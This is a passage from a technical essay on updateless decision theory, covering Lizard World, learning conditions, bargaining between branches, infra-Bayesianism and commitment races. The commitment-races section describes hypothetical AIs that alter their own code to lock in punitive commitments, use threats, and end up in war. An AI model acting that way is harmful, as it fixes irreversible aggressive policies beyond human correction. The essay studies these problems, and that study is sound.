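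Demski's readers mostly didn't share his unease. Dai thought UDT's behavior here was fine. Another reader saw no difference between this game and a single mugging in which Omega asks for a recurring payment. A third would always pay when the game used a coin but leaned towards never paying when it used a digit of pi, since a different digit would conflict with other things they knew. Demski admitted the example only persuades people who already agree with him, and said his next example made the point better.

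### Lizard World

A UDT agent pays Omega only if it has seen enough to be confident that it is playing Omega's game and its prior contains nothing else that bears on the decision. Demski finds the second condition implausible. An agent needs a broad prior to learn about an unfamiliar world, and a broad prior such as Solomonoff's gives some weight to many strange worlds.

One of these might be Lizard World, where the agent could have found itself instead of on Earth. The lizards value updateful behavior for its own sake. They give a large reward to anyone whose policy matches what an updateful agent would do, including what it would do on Earth. (They make an exception for their own offer, because an agent that gives up money on Earth to please them is accepting a counterfactual mugging.)

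Demski gives Lizard World a prior probability of 50%, but a much smaller one is enough. Suppose it is 1%, with 99% for an Earth where Omega plays its game once, and suppose the lizards pay *R* to an agent that would refuse Omega. The policy of paying is worth

0.99 × $4,950 = $4,900.50,

and the policy of refusing is worth 0.01 × *R*. UDT therefore refuses whenever *R* is more than about $490,000.

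Suppose the reward is $1 million, which makes refusing worth $10,000. Even after decades on Earth without seeing a lizard, when the agent is as sure as anyone could be that it isn't in Lizard World, it still refuses Omega. The lizards' reward depends on what the agent would do on Earth, so learning that it is on Earth doesn't remove any term from the expected-value sum.

Very little updating would fix this case. If the agent could revise its odds before the coin toss, evidence slightly more than twice as likely on Earth as in Lizard World would reduce Lizard World's weight enough that it no longer outweighed the mugging, and the agent would pay.

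Demski's imaginary Bayesian replies that UDT gives up something in its actual situation only when it has a good reason to. Demski agrees that this is true if you trust the prior, but points out that a reason according to the prior isn't necessarily a good one.

### Gods and anti-lizards

In reply to Dai's example of the god and the apples, Demski said that evidence can reduce a god's influence on an updateful agent, but not the lizards' influence on an updateless one. If a hypothesis about a god gives each of ten observations half the probability that its rivals do, those observations reduce its odds by a factor of 1,024. Even far stronger evidence against Lizard World would make no difference to an updateless agent, because it obeys the lizards while knowing that they don't exist.

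Demski's reply to Dai's example works for gods who leave some trace, but it is weaker for a god who never intervenes in this life. An agent would expect the same observations whether or not such a god existed, so evidence barely affects the odds. To doubt that this god exists, an updateful agent has to rely mainly on its preference for simple hypotheses.

A preference for simplicity may not help against the lizards, because they might reward updateful behavior in every world. That hypothesis doesn't have to single out Earth, so it can be quite short. Demski noted, however, that if utility has an upper limit, lizards who spread their rewards over many worlds can offer little for what happens on Earth. They could avoid this by rewarding only agents that behave updatefully every time, in every world.

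One reader objected that a broad prior also contains anti-lizards, who reward people for paying Omega, so the lizards affect the decision only if they outweigh the anti-lizards. Demski conceded that he had overstated his case, but he didn't expect everything to cancel out. He now claimed that an agent with a broad prior will probably often respond more to imaginary worlds than to what it knows about its own world, unless someone has designed the prior to avoid the problem.

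This weaker claim seems right, because near-cancellation isn't enough. If the lizards have a weight of 1% and the anti-lizards 0.9%, with equal rewards, the agent still refuses Omega once the reward exceeds about $4.9 million, which is ten times the threshold without the anti-lizards. With no limit on rewards, the two weights would have to match exactly, and nobody has given a reason to expect that in every decision an agent will face.

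### Learning what someone values

The same thing can happen when an agent is learning values instead of facts. For example, the nosy rainbow hypothesis led a machine to make rainbows for humans who value puppies. Lizard World is another kind of nosy neighbor, because what happens there depends on what the agent does elsewhere.

Demski's example made the hypotheses as nosy as possible, but they don't need to be. Let each hypothesis care about the other world *k* times as much as its own. Making whatever humans turn out to value is still worth 95. Always making rainbows is worth

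0.5 × (100 + 100*k*) = 50 + 50*k*,

which is higher once *k* is above 0.9. That is still very nosy. But if rainbows were so cheap that the machine could make 1,000 units of value from them, the threshold would drop to 0.09. In general, the machine ignores what it has learned when *k* exceeds the value of the puppies it could make divided by the value of the rainbows. An easily satisfied wrong hypothesis therefore needs to be only slightly nosy.

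### Two definitions of learning

Demski proposed two conditions that would stop an agent from making such mistakes forever. Let P₀ be its prior, and let P₁, P₂ and so on be what the prior becomes after updating on the agent's first observation, its second, and so on. He called the first condition Learning-UDT:

for every *n* there is a time *tₙ* after which all the agent's decisions maximize expected utility according to P*ₙ*.

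This condition has to hold for P₀ as well, so the agent follows ordinary UDT apart from some early decisions. It also has to hold for all the later beliefs, so the policies that are best under those beliefs must eventually agree. The condition thus keeps UDT and restricts the prior. For example, it excludes the weekly mugging on one coin, because paying forever is best under P₀, never paying is best under the beliefs of an agent that has seen tails, and no agent can do both.

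The second condition, Eventual Learning, changes the decision theory instead:

at each time *t*, the agent follows UDT with the prior P*_f_*₍*ₜ*₎, where *f*(*t*) keeps increasing without limit.

The agent's prior here trails behind its observations. Suppose it trails by a year. The agent still responds to everything it saw this year, since a policy can take any observation as input, but it evaluates policies using last year's beliefs. If Omega tosses a new coin every week, the agent judges each toss by beliefs it held before the toss, so it pays every time. If Omega keeps using one coin, the agent pays for a year and then stops, because its prior now includes the result of the toss. The lizards lose their influence a year after the agent has seen enough of Earth.

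But before the toss, the agent expects that stopping after a year will lose it nearly all the money the weekly game was worth. It would like to bind its later self to keep paying, so an agent that satisfies Eventual Learning is not reflectively consistent. The imaginary Bayesian raises this objection. In 2024 Demski could reply that nobody had proved UDT to be reflectively consistent either. The tiling theorems that Demski and colleagues sketched a year later weaken that reply, although they assume that the prior is fixed and good enough to judge by.

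Eventual Learning also doesn't specify how far the prior should lag. If *f*(*t*) = *t*, there is no delay and the agent is completely updateful. Demski wanted slower updating, so that an agent that meets many muggings on independent coins would eventually learn to pay. He proposed Eventual Learning mainly to show what UDT can fail to do, and did not claim that rationality requires it.

The Bayesian also objects to Learning-UDT, on the grounds that Lizard World and an endless mugging are both possible, so requiring a prior that excludes them looks like advice to be "delusional". Demski granted for the moment that they are possible, and compared the restriction to assuming that the world contains no deadly traps. Nobody believes this, but exploring isn't rational if any untried action might be fatal, so a theorist studying learning may have to assume it. Demski also suspected that limited agents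 might satisfy the restriction automatically, because a link between branches exists only in the agent's beliefs about what it would have done, and a limited agent can hold only so many of those beliefs at once.

### Bargaining between branches

Another repair limits how much the agent must give up in one branch to benefit another. Demski credits Garrabrant and Diffractor, a pseudonymous researcher, with the suggestion that the branches of the prior could bargain over the agent's policy. *Geometric UDT*, by Demski, uses Nash bargaining, a standard model from game theory in which the parties choose the option with the largest product of gains over what each would get without a deal. This is equivalent to maximizing a weighted sum of the branches' utilities, but the bargaining determines the weights, so heads and tails might get unequal weights even if the coin is fair.

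In an example from Demski, an agent starts with $500, and Omega will approach it five times about the same coin. Each time the agent accepts Omega's offer, it loses $100 in the tails branch and gains $10,000 in the heads branch. The agent maximizes the product of its final wealth in the two branches, (500 + 10,000*n*) × (500 − 100*n*), where *n* is the number of acceptances.

| Offers accepted | Final wealth on heads | Final wealth on tails | Average | Product |
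|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | $5,450 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | $10,400 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | $15,350 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | $20,300 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | $25,250 | 0 |

Ordinary UDT maximizes the average, which rises by $4,950 with each acceptance, so it accepts all five offers and leaves the tails branch with nothing. The bargaining agent accepts only two, because a third would increase the wealth on heads by about half but reduce the wealth on tails by a third, and the product of the two would fall slightly.

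The answer depends on how much money you have. By the same formula, you would give up a little under half your starting wealth in the tails branch, so with $10,000 you would accept about 50 such offers. This fits Demski's feeling that it is reasonable to pay Omega for a while but not forever.

The example also assumes that both branches have $0 if they fail to agree, which is hard to defend. Without a deal, nobody pays Omega and both branches keep their $500. Compared with that outcome, the tails branch loses from every acceptance, so it has no reason to agree to any. Demski acknowledges the underlying problem that the branch that benefits has nothing to offer the branch that pays. He asks the reader to imagine that an agreement to pay Omega sometimes is part of some larger bargain, and calls the whole proposal "hand-wavy".

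Bargaining looks more promising against the lizards. Suppose there are many muggings on Earth and the agent accepts a fraction *s* of them. Earth's gain is proportional to *s*, and the lizards' reward is *R* × (1 − *s*). The product of the two is largest when *s* is one half, whatever *R* is, so a larger reward doesn't make the agent refuse more of them. If Earth also has 99 times the bargaining power, to match its prior weight, the agent accepts 99% of them. Under ordinary UDT, a large enough reward would make it refuse them all. Demski hoped for a result of this kind. He suggested that a fair prior might keep the agent from indulging a "greedy" branch, one with supposed links to too many others, but he left working this out as an open problem.

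### Soto's objection

Soto (2024) had already argued in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that a really satisfactory way to implement updatelessness seems unlikely to exist. In the discussion of Demski's essay, he objected to learning on the same grounds as policy selection, that an agent can't both use a piece of information and get the benefits of ignoring it. He thought the discussion should stop avoiding this tradeoff.

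Demski answered that an agent could accept Omega's offer a limited number of times, or some fraction of the time, and so get part of the benefit of being updateless without sacrificing too much in any one branch. Soto replied that this works only for an agent that faces several such decisions. An agent that faces five identical decisions can be updateful in some and updateless in others, but in each one it has to choose. Demski saw no conflict between the two views, since he was mainly interested in repeated situations.

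In the table, the agent that accepts two offers is fully updateless about those and fully updateful about the other three. Each refusal saves $100 on tails and costs $10,000 on heads. Soto is therefore right that an agent that bargains must still choose between updating and not updating in each case. But bargaining limits the total that one branch can take from another, and the lack of such a limit makes Lizard World and the endless mugging so damaging.

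Soto's practical advice, as in his exchange with Ngo, was to study our actual circumstances. Researchers could, for instance, look for safe ways to extract information from humans or ask which possible worlds we are willing to give up on. Demski agreed that theories need simplifying assumptions but thought such theories could still be useful. Newton's theory of gravity, for example, is wrong but in practice makes mostly the same predictions as general relativity.

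### What no agent can learn

Demski left open the conditions under which UDT is compatible with Eventual Learning, but thought Diffractor had made some progress on this. In *UDT1.01* (2024), Diffractor set out to adapt UDT for agents with limited computing power. Diffractor wanted an algorithm that people could prove good things about, but reported at the start that the attempt "didn't quite succeed". The series was planned as ten posts, with the algorithm in the eighth, but its page listed only five by December 2025.

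The opening post of *UDT1.01* shows why some restriction is unavoidable. Consider an agent that makes one of two observations at each step and then takes one of two actions, for ten steps. It could face 1,023 different situations, so it has 2^1023 policies, a number with 308 digits. If predictors can respond to the whole policy, then for each policy there is a possible environment that rewards it and punishes every other. One example is an environment with lizards who insist on an unbroken record of updateful behavior. No agent can do well in all these environments, because the policy rewarded in one is punished in the rest.

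Learning theorists have a simpler version of this problem. Suppose you want to learn which strings of 20 bits have some property. There are about a million strings, and if the property could be anything, you could check half of them and still know nothing about the other half. You can learn only if you assume something that narrows down the possible rules. Diffractor argues that people who write about UDT hide the equivalent assumption in the prior. The agent appears to need no data because whoever described the problem has already put a huge amount of information about the environment into its starting beliefs. Diffractor predicts that if anyone finds a prior with which UDT behaves well, that prior will put most of its weight on a much smaller class of environments that an agent can learn.

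### Limiting the influence of other branches

*UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* relies on the restriction that decisions have separate effects. The agent's action in one situation may change the chance of an observation anywhere else, including in branches it will never see, but the size of that change can't depend on what the agent does in other situations. The probability of each observation is then an affine function of the policy (a weighted sum plus a constant). Describing such an environment for ten steps takes roughly two million numbers, compared with more than 10³⁰⁰ without the restriction.

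This excludes Dai's game with the two numbered copies, where the effect of one copy's choice depends entirely on the other's. It also excludes lizards who reward only an unbroken record, because a single refusal then matters only if the agent makes all the others too. It allows lizards who respond to each refusal separately.

The restriction limits what those lizards can demand. Define a decision's influence on an event as the amount by which it can change the event's probability. Separate influences add up, and a probability can't go below 0 or above 1, so all the influences on one event add up to at most 1. Suppose the lizards give out a single prize of $1 million, and 1,000 muggings on Earth have equal influence on who gets it. Each refusal raises the chance of winning by at most 0.1 percentage points. By the agent's prior, this is worth no more than

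0.01 × 0.001 × $1,000,000 = $10,

against $4,900.50 for paying, so the agent pays.

A more general bound follows from the same fact. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, concern for some event at the start of the agent's life can override what is best in its present situation only if, roughly, the agent's influence on that event is greater than the prior probability of being in this situation. The expected number of such situations the agent meets is the sum of their prior probabilities. Each probability is smaller than the corresponding influence, and the influences add up to at most 1, so the agent meets at most one such situation on average.

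This is the clearest positive result about learning in this work, but it has gaps. The average is weighted by the agent's own prior, so an agent whose actual world seemed very unlikely at the start might still give way to the same early event repeatedly. The bound also applies to only one event at a time. In the endless mugging, Omega makes a separate payment each week that depends on a single decision, so the restriction allows that game, and a UDT agent that believes in it keeps paying.

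### Infra-Bayesianism

Kosoy's mathematical theory of agents, which she developed with Diffractor, is called infra-Bayesianism. It offers a way for an agent to update and still agree with its earlier self. An infra-Bayesian agent doesn't need to settle on one description of the world. It considers a set of environments, Ψ, and judges each policy by the worst result it could have in any of them:

score(π) = min E[*U* | π, *e*], taken over every environment *e* in Ψ.

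Each environment responds only to the agent's actions, not to its policy. But which environment is worst may depend on the policy, which is how the theory represents predictors. For the mugging, the set needs two environments. In one, Omega predicts payment and gives $10,000 on heads. In the other, it predicts refusal and gives nothing. The Nirvana trick assigns an infinite reward whenever the agent proves the prediction wrong. The worst case is then always one in which Omega predicted correctly, so paying scores $4,950 and refusing scores $0.

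After seeing tails, an ordinary Bayesian would throw away the heads branch. According to *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, the infra-Bayesian agent keeps two numbers from it. One is λ, the probability of reaching its present situation. The other is *b*, the expected utility that comes from all the cases in which it didn't get here. It then scores a policy by

λ × (expected utility from here) + *b*.

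If Omega predicted payment, λ is 0.5 and *b* is 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000, so paying scores 0.5 × (−$100) + $5,000 = $4,950. If Omega predicted refusal, *b* is zero and refusing scores $0. These match the scores from before the toss, so the agent still wants to pay. In general, the earlier and later selves always agree on what to do, a result Diffractor calls a "surprisingly trivial theorem". To apply it, the agent has to know what it would have done in the situations it didn't reach, but not what it will do from now on.

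The theorem guarantees that an agent agrees with its earlier self, but such an agent can still fail to learn. Suppose both environments include Lizard World, with a weight of 1% and a reward of $1 million. When the agent finds itself on Earth, the lizards' $10,000 (1% of $1 million) goes into *b* for the environment where Omega predicts refusal. It stays there however much the agent sees of Earth, so the agent refuses Omega, just as a UDT agent would. Ensuring that the agent also learns requires restricting the set of environments.

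### Deferring to an earlier self

If the agent has to learn how its actions affect other branches, its earlier and later selves may disagree about those effects, and it needs a rule for which to trust. Diffractor starts from the idea that waiting usually helps, much as in Good's theorem about free evidence, and argues that, under certain assumptions, a logical inductor will also come to believe that it should think longer before it decides. The assumption Diffractor calls the most critical and dubious is that deciding now has no special advantage, meaning that for every action, the agent expects tomorrow's estimate of the action's value to be at least as high as the value of committing to it today. This fails when a weak predictor can see a commitment the agent makes now but can't work out what the agent's smarter later self will do. It also fails if the agent expects its later estimates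 to be wrong in a predictable way.

*UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* therefore has the agent use its current beliefs to evaluate an action's ordinary future effects, and the beliefs of the most recent self that didn't yet know which branch it was in to evaluate effects on other branches. That self could still have made a commitment, and an earlier one would have preferred to wait for more information. In Nesov's mugging, the agent consults its self from just before it learned how the coin landed, when it already knew all about Omega.

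This would be much better than consulting a newborn agent, but it doesn't cover every case. In the endless mugging, the right self to consult each week is the one from just before the toss, and it always recommends paying. In the Lizard World case, the agent has to consult a self that didn't yet know whether it was on Earth, which may mean going back to before its first observation. So the rule still depends on that early self thinking the agent's later decisions have limited influence.

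The agent counts the earlier self's wishes as amounts of utility, so it can override them if the stakes turn out to be much higher than that self expected. Diffractor compares these wishes to a promise you made when you thought a life might depend on it. You might break the promise to save the world, but you would keep it if you could find an easy way to do both.

### Early beliefs about later questions

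The agent also needs its earlier selves to have opinions about situations they never considered. Diffractor calls an observation plannable if the agent could have decided in advance how to react to it, and unplanned if it couldn't or didn't. An early self can't list answers to every question that might come up, so in the fifth post of *UDT1.01* it leaves behind a procedure that a later self can query.

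The procedure thinks for a time proportional to the length of the question. It might spend 12 seconds on the trillionth digit of pi and 15 seconds on the quadrillionth. That is far too little time to compute either, so the agent remains ignorant enough to pay in a counterlogical mugging. If Omega bets on whether 206,892,346 is even, the procedure finds the answer at once and the agent refuses. This settles how much mathematics to forget, but the answer depends on how Omega phrases the offer. If Omega wrote a digit's position in unary, as a row of that many ones, the procedure would have time to calculate the digit.

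To build such a procedure from a logical inductor, Diffractor imagines a hotel with infinitely many floors, in which longer mathematical sentences are on higher floors. Traders carry money upwards and bet on the sentences they pass. They may look only at prices on the same floor or lower, from the same day or earlier. This restriction makes it possible to work out what price the market would have given a sentence on some past day without first computing infinitely many other prices.

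The construction has problems that Diffractor couldn't solve. In an ordinary logical inductor, traders can profit if the agent's current estimate of its utility differs from the estimate it expects to make later, and their bets correct the mismatch. In the hotel, the later estimates may be on higher floors, which those traders can't access. One of Diffractor's arguments, meant to show that an agent would choose to adopt a certain algorithm, relied on such bets.

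The early market's beliefs about very distant questions will also be worthless. A trader who carries money far up the hotel waits a very long time to get it back, and can't correct many prices in the meantime. Diffractor was almost certain that, for any fixed multiple of *n*, the market on day *n* can correctly price sentences up to that length, but beyond some point the quality has to fall. A later self could safely ignore worthless advice if the early self also believed that decisions so far in the future would hardly affect it.

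But nothing in the market ensures that it will believe this. Traders who bet fractions of a cent can set the price of a claim that some distant decision greatly influences the early agent, and lose almost nothing if they are wrong. If they do this for many decisions at once, the total influence has no limit, and the agent can get stuck with terrible choices from its first days. Diffractor suggests making traders bid for influence in an auction, where they would have to stake real money on every such claim and would soon run out. Nobody has yet worked out how to add the auction to a logical inductor.

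## Agents with different priors and early commitments

In the cases so far, a bad prior has mainly hurt the agent that holds it. When two updateless agents meet, each can also suffer from the other's prior.

### A game of Chicken

In the game of Chicken, call driving straight on Hawk and swerving Dove, and let the payoffs be as follows.

| | The other plays Dove | The other plays Hawk |
|---|---|---|
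| You play Dove | 2 each | 1 for you, 3 for the other |
| You play Hawk | 3 for you, 1 for the other | 0 each |

Suppose you think the other player will choose Dove with probability *q*, whatever you do. Hawk is then worth 3*q* to you and Dove is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + *q*, so Hawk is better whenever *q* is above one half. If *q* is 0.8, for example, Hawk is worth 2.4 and Dove is worth 1.8, so you commit to Hawk.

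Suppose two agents each assign probability 0.8 to the other yielding, and each commits to Hawk before learning about the other. Each expects 2.4 but gets 0, and each would have gotten 2 if both had played Dove. Their priors disagree even though both use the number 0.8, because the first agent thinks the second will probably yield and the second thinks the first will.

An updateful agent that saw the other agent's commitment to Hawk in time would play Dove and get 1 instead of 0. An updateless agent can do the same if its policy is to yield to such commitments. But an opponent that foresees this policy has a strong reason to commit to Hawk, since it would then get 3. How much the policy encourages such commitments depends on which other agents it might face.

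The crash also depends on each agent treating the other's choice as independent of its own. Suppose the other agent reasons exactly as you do, and so makes the same choice, with probability *s*. If it doesn't, you still expect it to play Dove with probability 0.8. Hawk is then worth (1 − *s*) × 2.4 and Dove is worth 2*s* + (1 − *s*) × 1.8, so Dove is better once *s* is above about 0.23. Two copies of one program should easily meet that condition, but agents built by different people, with different priors, may well not.

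### Commitment races

A commitment race is a situation in which each agent wants to bind itself before the others do. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argued that "consequentialists", agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about, can get caught in such races and commit too soon, with disastrous results. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat even if this rewards bad behavior, unless it is worried enough about its reputation. It also makes threats whenever it expects the victim to give in and not retaliate. If two of these agents play Chicken, the first to throw out its steering wheel wins, because the other will then swerve to avoid a crash.

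"First" here refers to the order in which each agent learns about the others' commitments and makes its own, not to clock time. An agent can therefore lose the race just by thinking about its opponent. If it works out that the opponent will have committed to Hawk, its best response is Dove.

According to *The Commitment Races problem*, agents have a strong incentive to make themselves updateless as soon as possible, because going updateless "is like making a bunch of commitments all at once". An agent then has to decide how long to think about game theory and other agents before it fixes its policy. Thinking longer would improve the policy, but in the meantime the agent may learn about commitments that it would rather have preempted. Demski once described what happens when two UDT agents meet as "a race to make the most uninformed decision".

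The disaster can happen even when neither side is greedy. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AIs think briefly about game theory, and then each modifies itself to punish bullies heavily. One counts it as bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. Years later they meet and end up in all-out war.

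The two standards can divide the same land differently. Suppose A and B have 90 equally good plots to share, and B has no use for more than 45. The Nash solution gives them 45 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could have got, which is 90 for A and 45 for B, so A gets 60 and B gets 30. If A has adopted the second standard and B the first, they claim 105 plots between them, and each thinks that its own claim is fair and that the other is a bully.

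An obvious objection is that no intelligent agent would be so stupid, since even a human reader can see the war coming. Kokotajlo replied that agents collectively benefit from learning more before they commit, but each benefits from committing earlier. They will balance the two motives, and so will commit before they know as much as would be best. They may also make mistakes that nobody has anticipated. Another objection is that costly fights are fairly rare among humans. He answered that an AI can bind itself much more firmly by altering its code, and may have less reason to worry about its reputation. He wasn't certain that the problem was big, but he recalled resolving to be updateless when he first heard of the idea, and was glad that he had been unable to commit to anything at the time.

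One reader pointed out that a commitment is useless unless the other side learns of it. If a driver in a game of chicken puts on a blindfold, the opponent gains nothing by throwing out the steering wheel. Kokotajlo thought that races to commit could still happen, because whether a driver should wear a blindfold depends on what they expect the other driver to do. If each driver wrongly expects the other to keep watching, they can still crash. A blindfold is also less useful if the driver has already predicted the opponent's behavior in detail, since the driver can't easily forget that prediction.

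### Soto and Yudkowsky

Soto's trade-off between using information and benefiting from ignoring it becomes sharper when the information is about another player. In his 2024 essay, he considered being aggressive exactly when the other player isn't. This avoids every crash, but it lets the other player control your action. You can also lose this control without seeing the other player's move, because thinking about the game's basic incentives may already tell you something about what they will do, and you may wish you had committed first.

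An agent can't regain control by learning everything first and then deciding which information to use. If that decision depends on what the agent has learned, an opponent can still influence it. If it doesn't, the agent made the decision in advance using its prior.

Yudkowsky disagreed that an updateless agent would be frightened of information. He wrote that such an agent responds to new information as its past self would have wanted in that branch, so "you should never need to remain ignorant of anything". Learning how Omega's coin landed doesn't harm an agent that will pay anyway. The exception would be if some perverse agent punished others merely for knowing something, but Yudkowsky thought that agent would itself lose value by doing so.

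Soto completely agreed that an updateless agent can learn whatever it likes, and had called it "scared" as an exaggeration to illustrate his point. The agent must use its prior to decide whether and how its later actions should depend on a particular piece of information. More dependence lets it respond well in some situations but lets other agents exploit it in different ones. The right amount depends on the agent's beliefs, so updateless agents with different priors will choose different policies, which may clash.

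The game of Chicken makes this concrete. Suppose you will be able to see whether the other player has committed to Hawk before you move. By your prior, 20% of opponents will have committed whatever you do, and the rest will yield if you play Hawk. A policy of always playing Hawk is worth 2.4. A responsive policy, which plays Dove against committed opponents and Hawk against the rest, is worth

0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6,

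so an updateless agent would choose to respond. But some of those who would otherwise yield may foresee the responsive policy and commit to Hawk because of it. If they make up a fraction *r* of all opponents, the responsive policy is worth

(0.8 − *r*) × 3 + (0.2 + *r*) × 1 = 2.6 − 2*r*,

which is less than 2.4 once *r* is above 0.1. An agent whose prior puts *r* at 5% lets its action depend on what it sees. An agent that puts *r* at 20% looks at exactly the same thing and drives straight on. Yudkowsky is right that neither of them needs to avoid looking. But if two agents of the second kind meet, they crash with their eyes open.

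A reader of Soto's essay thought that updatelessness should prevent races altogether, because an updateless agent can consider every policy, including ordinary updating, and adopt that one whenever it looks best. It should therefore do at least as well as an updateful agent. This is correct if policies are judged by the agent's own prior. An updateless agent at *r* = 5% does choose the updateful policy and expects to gain by it. Soto answered that the prior may be missing a great deal, especially about other agents, whose behavior is far more complicated than a coin toss. In the first game above, each agent thought that Hawk was worth 2.4. Considering all the other policies didn't help, because each agent ranked them by the same mistaken belief.

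Greater intelligence doesn't obviously solve this either. Soto thought bargaining was more like a machine playing the board game Go against a copy of itself than against a human. As the machine improves, beating a human gets easier, but beating a copy of itself doesn't, because the copy improves too. Smarter agents can find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to take a little more than their share. Soto thought it less than 50% likely that most superintelligences will settle on the same degree of updatelessness and coordinate easily.

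He was also unsure which kind of agent would last longer. Committing to Hawk is like staking your whole fortune on every favorable bet, which gives the highest average wealth but usually ends in ruin. Updateful agents avoid that ruin, so they may outlast agents that commit to Hawk, or they may lose most of what they have to agents that bully them.

### Refusing to reward the winner

Yudkowsky gave a separate answer to commitment races in the discussion of Kokotajlo's post. He thought they occur only between agents that in some sense "act like idiots" when they face someone who appears committed. Suppose two players will share $10 if they can agree on a division and get nothing otherwise. You think $5 each is fair, and the other player demands $6. Yudkowsky would accept the demand with a probability slightly below 5/6. At 82%, the other player gets an average of $4.92 by demanding $6, less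 than the $5 they would get by proposing an even split. Committing earlier doesn't help them, because your response makes the demand unprofitable whenever they make it.

In the game of Chicken, the same method is to answer a committed Hawk with Hawk slightly more than a third of the time. The committed player then averages slightly less than the 2 it would have got if both had played Dove. If your opponent commits to Hawk anyway, you average just under 2/3, whereas yielding would have given you 1. An updateful agent would yield, so only a fairly updateless agent could follow this policy.

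If the two sides disagree about fairness, the method limits the damage but doesn't prevent it. B, who thinks 45 plots each is fair, would accept A's demand for 60 plots slightly less than three-quarters of the time. The rest of the time, neither would get any land, which is still a much better result than a war.

But another participant pointed out that A could use the same method and punish B in proportion to how far B's standard of fairness is from A's. B would then have a reason to adopt A's standard, just as Yudkowsky's policy was meant to give A a reason to adopt B's. Whether each agent should stand firm or adapt depends on which of them is more likely to adapt, and each has to estimate that from its prior. Yudkowsky denied that sufficiently smart agents would compete in this way, and said they would act so that nobody had a reason to try to outsmart them. The participant accepted that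 a superintelligence might do this, but did not see why most would.

Wei Dai, who had been thinking about the problem on and off since 2009, wasn't sure that a good solution existed even in theory. He didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky agreed that there was "some basic structural issue" that he didn't know how to resolve. He had meant only to describe properties that a solution would need. Kokotajlo expected that agents worthy of being called rational would handle such cases gracefully, but he worried that people might build AI systems on a simpler theory, and that those systems might get caught in a race before they had improved on it.

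A later proposed solution, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (April 2025; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), at first relied on the idea that an agent can resist influence by not simulating its opponent until it has committed. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, but still thought the proposal might work in a more limited way, by preventing disaster when both sides race and their commitments overlap only a little.

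### Possibilities an agent has not thought of

So far both players have had a probability for everything that matters. A real agent may commit before it has thought of some relevant possibility. For instance, B may never have heard of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, and so may not have considered that a reasonable opponent could ask for 60 plots. Open-minded updatelessness, proposed in 2023, deals with this kind of ignorance. Macé and colleagues developed it at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organization, in the hope of preventing AI systems from making catastrophic commitments, and Demski later defended his own version.

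They say that an agent's awareness grows when it first conceives of a possibility. For example, a player might discover a crucial rule halfway through a board game. Bayesian updating can't represent this change. As a participant in the discussion pointed out, an agent that is certain that either X or Y is true stays certain of this however much it updates. If it then thinks of a third possibility, Z, updating leaves Z with a probability of zero.

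One well-known proposal, reverse Bayesianism, keeps the ratios between the old probabilities. If X had 60% and Y had 40%, and the agent gives a new possibility Z 50%, then X falls to 30% and Y to 20%. The rule doesn't determine how much Z should get. Critics also note that thinking of Z may be evidence about X and Y, in which case the old ratio should change.

Macé and colleagues distinguish two ways to be updateless when an agent becomes aware of a new possibility. A closed-minded agent ignores the possibility and keeps to its plan. This makes it consistent over time, but the plan may be bad, and sometimes the agent can't follow it, as when a newly discovered rule forbids the planned move. An open-minded agent asks what prior it should have had at the start if it had been aware of everything it is aware of now. It then follows the policy that ranks highest under this revised prior, among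 those that fit what it has already done.

The agent doesn't revise its prior to reflect how things turned out. If it had never considered that Omega might exist, it would now give that possibility a suitable prior probability, but it would not lower the probability of heads because the coin landed tails. It can therefore keep paying Omega. The definition doesn't specify how the agent should set the new probabilities. It might treat all the possibilities as equally likely or consider, for example, what sorts of opponent evolution tends to produce.

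### Optimal or safe from exploitation

Macé and colleagues use a version of Chicken with different payoffs to show how open-mindedness can leave an agent worse off. Alice plays against a predictor that moves first but can foresee her whole policy. She gets 0 if she drives on and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor drives on, and −10 if they crash. A normal predictor swerves if it foresees that Alice would drive on whatever it does, and otherwise drives on. A "crazy" predictor always drives on.

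| Alice's response when the predictor drives on | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 0 | −10 |
| Swerve | −1 | −1 |

If Alice gives the crazy type a prior probability of *p*, driving on is worth −10*p* and swerving is worth −1. She should swerve if *p* is above 1/10.

Now suppose she has never thought of crazy predictors. She plans to drive on and is certain that the predictor will swerve. When it drives on instead, the idea of a crazy predictor occurs to her. A closed-minded Alice ignores the idea and keeps driving, while an open-minded Alice works out what *p* should have been. If she settles on 1/2, driving on is worth −5 and swerving −1, so she swerves.

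But a normal predictor can foresee this, so it drives on to make Alice think of crazy predictors, and she swerves. She gets −1 against that predictor, instead of the 0 she would have got by keeping to her original plan. Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable if an opponent does best by making it aware of something, and the agent then does worse against that opponent than if it had kept to its earlier policy.

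Whenever the revised *p* is above 1/10, Alice's only optimal policy by her revised prior is to swerve, but she is safe from exploitation only if she drives on. No method of choosing policies can therefore guarantee both optimality and safety from exploitation in every problem where awareness grows. If Alice had settled on a *p* of 1/20, driving on would have been worth −0.5 and would have been both optimal and unexploitable.

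Macé and colleagues define a version of open-mindedness for each goal. Under the first, the agent always follows its revised prior. Under the second, it does so unless that would make it exploitable, in which case it keeps to a policy it accepted before its awareness grew. They prefer the first because they think the second gives too much weight to avoiding exploitation. If Alice follows the second version, she crashes into every crazy predictor she meets, even after realizing that they exist.

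This preference seems reasonable, because the loss of 1 against a normal predictor doesn't really come from learning something late. If Alice had known about both types from the start and given each a probability of 1/2, she would have adopted the same policy of swerving, and the normal predictor would have exploited it in the same way.

### Influence over what others think of

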